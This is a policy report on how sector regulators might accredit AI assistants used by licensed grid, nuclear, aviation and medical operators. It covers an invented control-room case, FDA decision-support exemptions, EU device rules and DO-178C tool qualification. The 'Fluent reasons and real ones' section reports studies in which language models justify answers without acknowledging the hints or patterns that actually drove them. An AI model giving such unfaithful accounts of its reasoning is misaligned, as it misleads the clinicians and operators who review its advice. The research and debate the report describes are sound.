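# How sector reliability regulators might accredit AI tools used by licensed operators

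## Licensed operators, their software and what accreditation means

Airline pilots, nuclear reactor operators, clinicians and the dispatchers who run the high-voltage grid must hold a licence or certificate, because their mistakes can hurt people who had no say in them. They also work through software, which increasingly relies on learned models, including the large language models behind everyday chatbots. Often, no one has accredited these AI tools, although the operators who use them had to pass an examination and can lose their credentials.

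Accrediting an AI tool would give it something comparable to an operator's licence. A body with the authority to do so would formally find that a named version of the tool meets stated requirements for a named use. Medical device regulators, aviation authorities and grid reliability bodies already approve or control software, but they attach the approval to different things, and those differences matter more when the software gives advice.

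In this report, a *licensed operator* is a person who must hold a licence or certificate to do a safety-critical job. The *licence holder* is the company or institution that answers to the regulator for the operation, usually called a *registered entity* on the US grid. An *AI assistant* is software that uses a learned model to give a licensed operator information, recommendations or draft actions.

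### The person's licence and the company's

On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The task force that investigated it found that operators had too little preparation for emergencies. *System Personnel Training Reliability Standards* (2010), a US federal notice on the training of grid staff, quotes its conclusion that this "training deficiency contributed to the lack of situational awareness". Nobody declared an emergency while people could still have intervened, and after that the failures spread faster than anyone could respond. The task force asked for better training and certification of operators and their support staff. *Operating Personnel Credentials* (2005), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, gives a similar reason for certification, which is to ensure minimum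 competencies. There isn't time to review each of a dispatcher's decisions during an emergency, so the dispatcher's competence has to be checked beforehand.

The company needs its own permission, and US nuclear law defines it separately from the individual operator. In the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a "facility licensee" is the company that holds or seeks the plant's licence, while "licensee" alone means an individual operator or senior operator. An operator is someone licensed to manipulate a control, meaning apparatus that directly affects the reactor's reactivity or power level. The definition depends on manipulating those controls, which a purely advisory tool does not do.

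The individual operator's licence is narrow. Under the conditions in the eCFR, the holder cannot transfer it, and it covers one facility and only the controls named in it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Operator Licensing* (2022), it expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the job. The two licences also depend on each other. According to the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*, the company must certify that an applicant has met its training and experience requirements. The applicant must also pass a medical check and an examination, whose written part for reactor operators has 75 multiple-choice questions. The company must vouch for the operator's competence again at renewal. So even though humans have broad general ability, the regulator approves a particular person for particular equipment, for a limited time, and relies partly on the employer's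 word. Approving software "for control rooms" in general would be much less strict.

### Accreditation and its neighbours

Standards bodies use *accreditation* in a stricter sense than the one above. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the common vocabulary in *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020). It starts from *conformity assessment*, which means demonstrating that something, such as a product, process, person, organisation, set of data or claim, fulfils specified requirements.

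ISO/IEC call a statement vouching for a product a declaration if it comes from the product's maker, and a certification if it comes from a body independent of both maker and user. Accreditation is one level above certification, where an independent body attests that an *assessor* is competent, impartial and consistent in doing specific assessments. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 17011, *Conformity assessment* (2017), sets requirements for the accrediting bodies themselves. ISO reviewed it in 2023 and left it in force.

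*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, gives an example of these tiers from workplace equipment. The US workplace safety agency OSHA requires certain products to meet safety requirements. It recognises private laboratories as competent to assess the products and audits the laboratories, which then do the assessments. In the strict vocabulary, then, accreditation could apply to a laboratory that tests AI assistants for control rooms, but not to the assistants themselves.

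ISO/IEC define a second party as one with a user's interest in the thing being assessed, and give regulators that implement product-safety legislation as an example. A transmission company that tests software before buying it is also a second party. Because the ISO/IEC vocabulary has no term for a second party's attestation, it has no name for a regulator's own finding about a tool. This report therefore uses "accreditation" in a wider sense, to mean recognition of the tool itself.

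Four other words overlap with accreditation, and people swap them freely:

- *Certification* reports a finding, normally an independent one, that requirements are met.
- *Qualification*, in aviation, means showing that a software tool is trustworthy enough for its output to replace a check that someone would otherwise make.
- *Authorisation* is permission to do a particular thing, usually within limits.
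- *Licensing* is permission that the law makes a condition of doing the activity at all.

A certificate is in effect a licence when a rule makes it compulsory. In the United States, NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires companies to fill their real-time posts with certificate holders, so a grid dispatcher cannot work in one of those posts without a certificate.

ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. It applies only within its scope. The issuing body can keep it valid by repeating some of the assessment (surveillance), restrict it temporarily (suspension) or revoke it (withdrawal). A scheme for AI tools would need rules for scope, surveillance, suspension and withdrawal, and the scope would probably be the hardest part to write.

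### Five things a regulator can approve

A regulator can gain some control over an AI assistant by approving the product, the tool's role in a process, the person who uses it, the organisation that deploys it, or one particular use.

Radio transmitters are an example of product approval. As Carnahan and Phelps describe, private bodies approved by the US communications regulator certify the devices, later check samples obtained from the supplier or the market, and report the results every year. Such an approval is only as good as the requirements behind it. Their primer gives the hypothetical example of a safety standard for coffee pots that covers the cord but not the heating element. A standard for grid assistants would be similarly incomplete if it covered cybersecurity but not the soundness of the advice.

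Aviation also approves tools according to their place in a process. The European Union's aviation safety agency set out the test in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). If someone fully and independently verifies everything a tool produces, the tool may not need qualification. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The same program might therefore need approval in one firm but not in another, depending on how each firm checks its output.

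The reactor operator's licence is the obvious example of approving a person. Organisations can need approval too, and the companies that run the grid's transmission control centres must be certified. Replacing the main control-room system is among the most common triggers for a new review, according to *Organization Certification* from the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), one of NERC's regional bodies. That system gathers measurements from the grid and sends commands back, so certification already brings software to the regulator's attention, though as a change in the company.

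Landing in fog is an example of a use that needs its own approval. An airline needs specific permission before its crews may land in very low visibility, even in an aircraft with the right equipment and certification. Such a landing therefore requires a certified aircraft, licensed pilots, an approved airline and a permitted use. Using an AI assistant would presumably require a similar set of approvals. Sectors differ in which of these approvals they rely on most.

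### How a language-model assistant differs from control software

Conventional control software follows rules that engineers wrote. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* gives the example, in its footnotes, of the reactor protection system, which acts automatically when a measured quantity passes a defined limit. A trained system instead learns from data both when to act and what to do. Engineers can list a protection system's inputs, specify the required response to each and test the system against that list. EASA warns that a learned system's behaviour may be hard to describe fully by working down from requirements in this way.

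A large language model goes further from the old pattern. Its developer trains it on a vast amount of text, and it composes an answer piece by piece by sampling from probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different occasions. The operator can also type anything into it. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, gives the example of a dispatcher who asks which outages affect "COI". A general chatbot may take that to mean a certificate of insurance, when the dispatcher means the California-Oregon Intertie, a major transmission path. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, a grid software firm with its own product to contrast with the chatbot. But the article also reports a national laboratory's findings that language models can invent data categories and can return a query in the wrong language despite instructions. The Texas grid operator, in ERCOT's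 *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), concluded that the models' probabilistic nature and their limits on how much text they can take in at once restrict their reliability in critical applications, and saw a place for them as supporting tools under expert oversight. Models have improved since, but they still work by sampling from probabilities.

The last difference is who controls the software after installation. Vendors often build an assistant on a *general-purpose model*, a large model that another company trained for many uses and may run on its own servers. If it does, that company can change the model remotely, and the assistant's behaviour may shift without anyone in the control room installing anything. Khuhro also describes models that run on the grid company's own premises, where someone on site would have to make any change.

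### Four degrees of involvement

"AI in the control room" covers very different arrangements, which can usefully be sorted by how much the software does before a person decides.

The least autonomous assistants only retrieve information. The California ISO, which runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability across much of the West, uses one that answers questions about operating procedures and cites the relevant passages, according to Khuhro. Assistants with a larger role recommend actions for the operator to carry out, and those at the next level prepare an action for the operator to approve. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* shows an alarm tool from the National Laboratory of the Rockies that reports falling frequency and then displays the prompt "Redispatch AGC? Y/N". AGC, or automatic generation control, adjusts power stations' output second by second, so the operator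 can turn the suggestion into a change on the grid with one keystroke. The most autonomous software acts without waiting for approval.

Aviation and nuclear regulators have drawn similar ladders. The fit below is approximate.

| Degree | What the operator still does | EASA level | NRC level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving information | Judges and decides | 1, assistance | 1, insight, or 2 if safety could be affected |
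| Recommending | Accepts or rejects, then carries out | 1, assistance | 2, collaboration, or 1 if safety could not be affected |
| Preparing an action | Approves or refuses | Between 1 and 2 | Closest to 2 |
| Acting | Supervises, or is absent | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |

EASA's levels track the human's role, while the NRC's also reflect the stakes. At EASA's highest level, Level 3, the human may be remote or not present at all, according to the agency's announcement of its latest guidance. The NRC's Level 1 covers only uses that would not affect plant safety, security or control. Including the stakes has some merit, because even a tool that only retrieves information can mislead an operator. If a search returns nine of the ten outages in force, an operator who plans around those nine will make the same mistake as one who followed bad advice. Preparing an action falls between levels on both scales,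 which is awkward because a hard-pressed control room is likely to find this arrangement the most useful.

### An invented case

The following invented case is set in a transmission control room, where staff monitor the high-voltage network and direct changes to it. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of about 140 such centres in the United States, including backups. These centres process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds.

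Part of that work is tracking equipment that is deliberately out of service. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, owners ask to take lines and generators out for maintenance or upgrades, and staff have traditionally gathered the records and run the calculations for each request by hand. Khuhro reports about 200 new transmission requests a day and roughly 3,000 active outages at any time in the western area that the California ISO oversees, so staff could plausibly overlook one.

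On a hot afternoon, line A trips (protective equipment disconnects it). Its power shifts to the lines around it, and line C now carries more than its limit. The certified operator on duty has minutes to reduce the load. An AI assistant reads the alarms and recommends closing a breaker to move part of the flow to line B, then lowering the output of one power station and raising that of another, which is called *redispatch*. The assistant cannot operate a breaker or instruct a power station. The operator reads the recommendation, approves it and carries it out through the ordinary control system.

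Line B has been out of service since the morning for maintenance. The outage is in the company's schedule, on another screen, but the recommendation treats the line as available. The extra output from the second power station can reach the city only over line C. That line overloads further and trips, cutting supply to part of the city.

A software vendor built the assistant on another company's general-purpose model and moved it to a newer version of that model a month before the event. Nobody yet knows why the recommendation left out the maintenance. The outage data may have been out of date, the model may have missed an entry it had received, or the vendor may never have connected the assistant to the schedule.

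If the assistant had been accredited, what would the accreditation have covered: the software, this use of it, or the company's way of using it? What earlier tests would have exposed the error, and would results from the older version still have counted? The operator approved the sequence, but people under pressure tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, so it is unclear how much protection the operator's approval offered. The customers who lost supply may want compensation from the operator, the transmission company, the vendor or the model's developer. Somebody would also have to decide whether other control rooms may keep using the assistant the next morning.

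## Approving a product for a stated use: medical device software

Medical device regulators approve a product for the use that its maker states. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this, and it has authorised well over a thousand products that contain AI. But Congress has also exempted much of the software that advises clinicians, provided the clinician can check the advice. Designers of an accreditation scheme for control rooms could borrow from either the approval process or the exemption, but the two require very different evidence.

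### When software is a device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. The FDA infers that intention from the company's labels, advertising and other statements. Software that uses sensors to detect a heart attack is a medical device, while an activity monitor with similar sensors that is sold for fitness is not.

Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the Act excluded software for hospital administration, healthy lifestyles, patient records and the storage or display of certain data, along with some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA applies the definition function by function, so one product can contain both regulated and unregulated functions.

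The intended use largely determines the software's risk class, the older product that the maker may compare the software with, and the evidence the FDA will expect. It also limits the approval, because the FDA has judged the software only for the stated users, patients and conditions. Because a maker that claims less has less to prove, companies have a reason to describe their products modestly.

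### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI devices are in Class II and reach the market through *510(k) clearance*. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already lawfully on sale. The two must share an intended use, and if the technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no new kind of safety question. The maker does not have to show that patients do better with the device than without it.

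A new kind of device has no predicate. If the risk is low or moderate, the maker can make a *De Novo* request, with evidence that general rules and any special conditions give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device category, and later makers can use the first product as their predicate. Class III devices need *premarket approval*, for which the maker must supply evidence about the device itself, normally including clinical studies. (The route can also affect whether injured patients may sue the maker.)

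The clearance of an insulin app called UpDoc shows that similarity to a predicate can support clearance without clinical studies. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app, a clinician sets a treatment plan for an adult with type 2 diabetes, including starting doses, maximum doses and glucose targets. The patient reports readings by typing or speaking, and the software calculates the next insulin instruction within that plan. The predicate, d-Nav, had the same intended use, users and settings. The supporting evidence was usability studies with patients and clinicians, software testing, a risk analysis and cybersecurity documents, and the summary's entry under "Clinical Studies" is "Not applicable".

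The review took less than three months, according to the dates in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. The app entered the market as a drug-dose calculator, under a regulation originally written for lung-function calculators. The classification fits because the dosing part is a calculator that follows fixed rules, and the FDA's agreement to certain future changes (a predetermined change control plan) requires it to keep doing so. Under the FDA's clearance letter, a major change to the intended use would still require a new application.

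### The exemption for decision support

Software that advises clinicians can avoid all three routes. Under the Cures Act it is not a device if its maker intends it to meet four criteria together:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-type test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about a patient or in general.
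3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads these criteria. The first two concern the software's inputs. Software may use a radiologist's written report but not the scan, and a single laboratory glucose result but not a continuous monitor's readings. Under the third, it may offer options but may not replace or direct the clinician's judgement. The user must also be licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body. Software that gives the same advice to patients is a device. The law therefore already treats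 the user's licence as a partial substitute for reviewing the product.

The fourth criterion matters most. The FDA recommends that makers state the intended use, identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and show the clinician relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or corrupted data. One of its examples is software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease by matching the patient's record to a clinical guideline. The software meets the criterion because the clinician can read the guideline and see how the patient fits it.

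In another example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but it needs review because the clinician cannot see which inputs it used, whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or which variables drove the recommendation. Accuracy does not decide either example, so a mediocre tool may not need review if it comes with a full explanation of its output, while a highly accurate tool with no explanation does.

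The FDA also does not think software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" can meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its recommendation. The agency adds that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, gets worse when people must act urgently. Software that searches patient records for signs of sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is therefore a device.

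Makers decide for themselves whether their products meet the exemption criteria, and they don't need to notify the FDA when they conclude that they do. An exempt product may therefore have had no outside review.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance was stricter. It treated software as a device if the software gave a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output, or supported time-critical decisions, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. The law firm King & Spalding objected in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that the agency had given the third criterion conditions Congress never wrote. Other critics included the chairman of the Senate health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

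On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced that guidance, and it issued a corrected version on 29 January. The main change concerns software that makes a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends to use *enforcement discretion*, meaning it will not enforce device requirements even though the software may still legally be a device. One example is a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA will still oversee the same tool if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Time pressure used to count against software under both the third and fourth criteria, but now counts only under the fourth.

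*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The next day, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026). A vendor now has more room to give firm advice without review, except in an emergency.

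### A sepsis model that nobody had to approve

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, built a model that regularly scored hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model to advise their licensed staff, although the FDA had not reviewed it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, about 7%. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those flagged stays involved sepsis. Its area under the curve was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. This figure is the chance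 that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

The study covered one health system, and Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. Even so, in 2022 the company overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. The FDA's guidance that year classed sepsis alerts as devices, and in 2024 the agency authorised another company's sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route.

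A clinician who reviews an alert can judge whether that patient has sepsis, but the missed 67% triggered no alerts, so even careful review could not have found them. Finding them took a research team with thousands of complete records. The exemption relies on independent review of one recommendation at a time, but a tool's error rate can only be measured across many cases.

### Fluent reasons and real ones

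A language model makes the fourth criterion harder to apply because it can write a clear explanation for almost any recommendation. The FDA wrote its examples mostly with guidelines, databases and published studies in mind, and its guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods a maker might disclose.

A model's stated reasons can differ from whatever produced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models then chose that letter more often and justified their answers without mentioning the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models have replaced all of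 these, but a maker that wants its model's explanations to count as evidence should have to show that they are more faithful.

How much this matters depends on what "the basis" of a recommendation means. It could mean the evidence that supports the advice. If an assistant recommends a drug and quotes a guideline and a laboratory result, the clinician can read both, and if they support the drug, it hardly matters how the model reached its recommendation. But "the basis" could also mean the process that produced the advice. The FDA partly adopts this reading in its guidance, since it wants clinicians to understand "how the logic was applied for the patient". A model's own account of its reasoning is weak evidence of that process.

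Omissions are the harder problem. If the model overlooks a patient's kidney disease, every sentence of its explanation might be correct and the dose it recommends might still be dangerous. A clinician who checked only the stated reasons would find nothing wrong. The FDA wants recommendations to be based on inputs that omit nothing material, but a list of the records given to a model doesn't show which ones it used.

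The criterion therefore suits an assistant that retrieves and quotes sources much better than one that weighs many facts and writes a conclusion. A fluent explanation alone should not qualify the second kind for an exemption. Its maker could show that when testers change a decisive fact in the record, the recommendation and its stated reason both change accordingly. Even then, a vendor that builds on another company's general-purpose model may be unable to describe the training data, which the guidance also calls for.

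### The European route

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also starts from a product's intended purpose, but it has no general exemption for advice that a clinician can check. Under the previous law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings among the functions that can be exempt, so the same feature can need approval in the EU but not in the US.

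The Regulation ranks software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions is normally in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Most other software is in Class I, where the maker can usually declare conformity itself. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the Regulation, so these classes may change.

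For devices in Class IIa and above, a *notified body* has to assess the maker's quality system and technical documentation. Makers choose and pay these bodies, which are mostly private organisations, and national authorities designate and monitor them. A notified body's certificates last up to five years, and it carries out surveillance audits at least once a year. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, notified bodies act as certifiers, and their designation by a national authority resembles accreditation in the strict sense. The EU AI Act adds requirements for many AI devices.

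The European arrangement, like OSHA's reliance on private laboratories, could suit a sector whose regulator employs few software specialists. Its weakness is that companies pay their own assessors, which is why the yearly audits and the authority's monitoring matter.

### How much evidence stands behind an authorisation

As of its 4 September 2026 update, the FDA's public list held 1,614 AI-enabled devices, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives a similar total. The list counts authorisations since 1995 and does not measure how many of these products hospitals use.

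Few authorised AI devices have been linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) summarises a study that looked for such trials of 1,357 authorised devices and found them for 34 (2.5%). Researchers had evaluated only three devices on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission. An older review of 691 devices, described in an earlier edition of the IntuitionLabs guide, found that 1.6% cited a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes.

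Makers may still have tested their products despite these figures. A company can fairly measure the accuracy of software that marks suspected bleeding on brain scans by running it on stored scans that experts have already read. This test provides much less evidence about whether patients do better once busy radiologists start using the marks. Evidence of outcomes in actual use is more important for an assistant that affects them only through a licensed person, and medicine has very little of it.

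The same review of 691 devices found that makers had recalled 5.8% of them. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation. Recall rates are a poor guide to how many devices are faulty, because a recall can be as mild as a software correction and a fault that nobody notices doesn't lead to one. But the timing suggests that ordinary use quickly exposes faults that premarket testing missed.

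### Language models at the edge of the system

The FDA has not authorised any general-purpose chatbot as a medical device. It is less clear whether it has authorised a product that contains a language model. After the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that none of the more than 1,500 AI devices the agency had authorised was generative. But UpDoc advertises its insulin app as FDA-cleared software with patient-facing large language models.

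The FDA's summary of the app names a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" but no language model. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes a design in which the language model talks to the patient and a locked algorithm sets the dose. Innolitics reads the public record similarly, but in June it could not tell whether the company's announcement was about the product cleared in December 2025 or a later version. Most likely, the FDA counts the dose calculator as the device and does not think the conversation around it makes the device generative. If so, the clearance is a precedent for letting a language model handle the conversation around a regulated calculation, but not for letting it choose the treatment.

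Other companies are seeking authorisation for more ambitious products. The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to several generative tools, including one from Harrison.ai that drafts radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The status gives a company closer contact with the agency during development but does not permit it to sell the product. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig," and many more companies keep to functions that need no authorisation.

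The August paper sketches how the FDA might review generative devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the agency would rate risk by what the software does, from offering information to acting alone, and by the consequences of a wrong output. It would assess competence much as doctors are assessed, through examinations, supervised practice and re-evaluation. A device would first take benchmark tests, and its maker would then confirm the results with real patient data or in clinical settings. The agency is also considering accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

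This comes close to a licence for software, but Lenz points out that a maker has to set its pass mark in advance, and the paper gives no method for deriving one when outputs vary and the model keeps changing. The FDA's page on the paper describes it as a basis for discussion that changes no policy, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech* that the agency received hundreds of comments. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, describes provider groups urging the agency to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. Those groups represent some of the licensed people whose review the exemption depends on.

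### The same rules in the control room

Under the FDA's approach, the control-room assistant that overlooked the outage on line B would need review because, much like a sepsis alarm, it recommended one specific sequence of actions to an operator who had minutes to respond. If it only looked up and quoted operating procedures during routine planning, it would probably be exempt.

Some of the medical model would transfer well. A grid regulator could require vendors to state who may use an assistant, for which tasks and with which data, and could approve a named version for that use alone. The FDA's advice about missing inputs would have been especially useful that afternoon. If the assistant had displayed, beside its recommendation, a warning that it had no current outage schedule, the operator would have had a specific reason to look at the other screen.

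The predicate would work badly for control-room assistants. Two insulin apps can share an intended use because insulin behaves in broadly similar ways across patients, but each transmission network has its own layout, limits and data systems. An assistant that works in one control room could therefore fail in the next, just as Epic's model performed poorly when researchers tested it on Michigan's patients. Product approval also covers only what the vendor supplies, and the line B error may have happened because nobody had connected the assistant to the company's schedule.

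Intended use is a harder problem, because an operator can ask a language-model assistant to find a procedure, summarise the morning's alarms and plan an emergency switching sequence, all in the same text box. The vendor could label it "for information only", and operators might still use it when a line trips. The FDA counts unclear bounds of intended use among the risks of generative AI (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The approach in its discussion paper would rate each function separately, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), but that works only if the vendor can list the functions and make the software refuse everything else.

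UpDoc's design suggests one way to do that. The language model would handle the conversation, while conventional software would calculate the power flows and reject any plan that used equipment out of service. A regulator could then approve that calculation for a single stated use. Innolitics points out that the main risk then becomes the language model passing the wrong facts to the calculation. Even a perfectly tested power-flow program would have sent the current down line B if the assistant had listed the line as available.

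## Matching the proof to the harm: aircraft software and cockpit tools

Aviation authorities decide how much work a software developer must do and document based on what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. Flight-control software needs far more evidence than cabin-lighting software because a fault in it may kill passengers. Authorities apply similar reasoning to the tools that engineers use to build aircraft software and to the tablets that pilots carry. But they developed this approach for software that people write line by line, and they are still working out how to extend it to machine-learning models.

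### How a failure gets a number

Airliner designers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong unnoticed. They call each bad outcome a *failure condition* and place it in one of five severity classes. For most classes, European and US guidance for large aeroplanes limits the average probability of the failure condition per flight hour. The class also determines the software level under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and that level sets how many objectives the developer must meet.

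| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too stretched to perform reliably | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, heavier workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
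| Minor | Slightly smaller margins or slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000, for reference only | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | E | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion limit comes from the accident record. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which left a budget of one accident in ten million hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget equally:

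(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The figure of 100 was a convenient round number. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a "major" failure at the highest rate allowed would happen about 30 times a year, and a "catastrophic" one about once in 330 years. Designers must also show that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

The severity class is a judgement that often depends on what the designers expect the crew to do. If they assume that pilots will notice a fault and correct it within seconds, they may class it as major instead of catastrophic. Boeing made this kind of assumption about a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, and two crashes showed it was wrong.

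A grid regulator that wanted to copy this method would first have to write its own severity table, deciding, for instance, whether cutting supply to part of a city for an hour is "major" or something worse. It would also have to decide how far to rely on the operator to catch the tool's mistakes, which would largely determine an advisory tool's rating.

### What a software level measures

The standards body RTCA published DO-178C in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. The standard sets objectives that the developer must meet and be able to show it has met, such as making the code comply with its detailed requirements. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but someone other than the author must verify 30 of the objectives at Level A, against 18 at Level B, five at Level C and two at Level D.

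The testing also gets more thorough. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision, and at Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome.

None of this measures how often the software fails. Pumps wear out at random, so engineers can estimate their failure rate by counting the broken ones. A software error produces the same wrong result whenever its triggering conditions arise, which may not happen for years. DO-178C therefore warns safety analysts not to treat a software level as a failure rate, so they cannot enter "Level A" into a calculation as a failure rate of one in a billion. The levels rest on the belief that more disciplined work leaves fewer dangerous errors. Airliners' safety record supports that belief, but nobody could confirm such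 low failure rates by testing alone.

A vendor that called its control-room assistant "aviation grade" would therefore be making a claim about how it built the product, and the buyer would still not know how often the assistant's advice is wrong.

### Which check does the tool replace?

Engineers use other software to write and check aircraft software, and a faulty tool could introduce an error or hide one. DO-330, which RTCA published alongside DO-178C, sets out how to qualify such tools. A tool needs qualification if the developer uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a process that DO-178C requires, and nobody verifies its output. Three criteria then determine how much scrutiny it gets:

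1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. An automatic code generator is an example.
2. The tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the developer also relies on its result to drop or reduce some other step. An example is a program that analyses source code for certain faults, if the developer then skips tests that would have looked for related ones.
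3. The tool could miss an error, but the developer drops nothing beyond the check that it automates. An example is a program that compares test results with the expected values.

The criterion and the software level together give one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
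| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The same code analyser can thus need TQL-4 on one project and TQL-5 on another, if the second team keeps the tests that the first team dropped. The qualification also covers only the tool's use on a particular system, so a team using it on another project must make its own case.

At TQL-5, the lowest level, the user states what the tool must do and shows that it does so in the user's own setting, without needing the tool maker's development records. The stricter levels require evidence of how the maker built the tool. A vendor that builds an assistant on another company's general-purpose model would struggle to supply that evidence, so under rules like these its product might never qualify above TQL-5.

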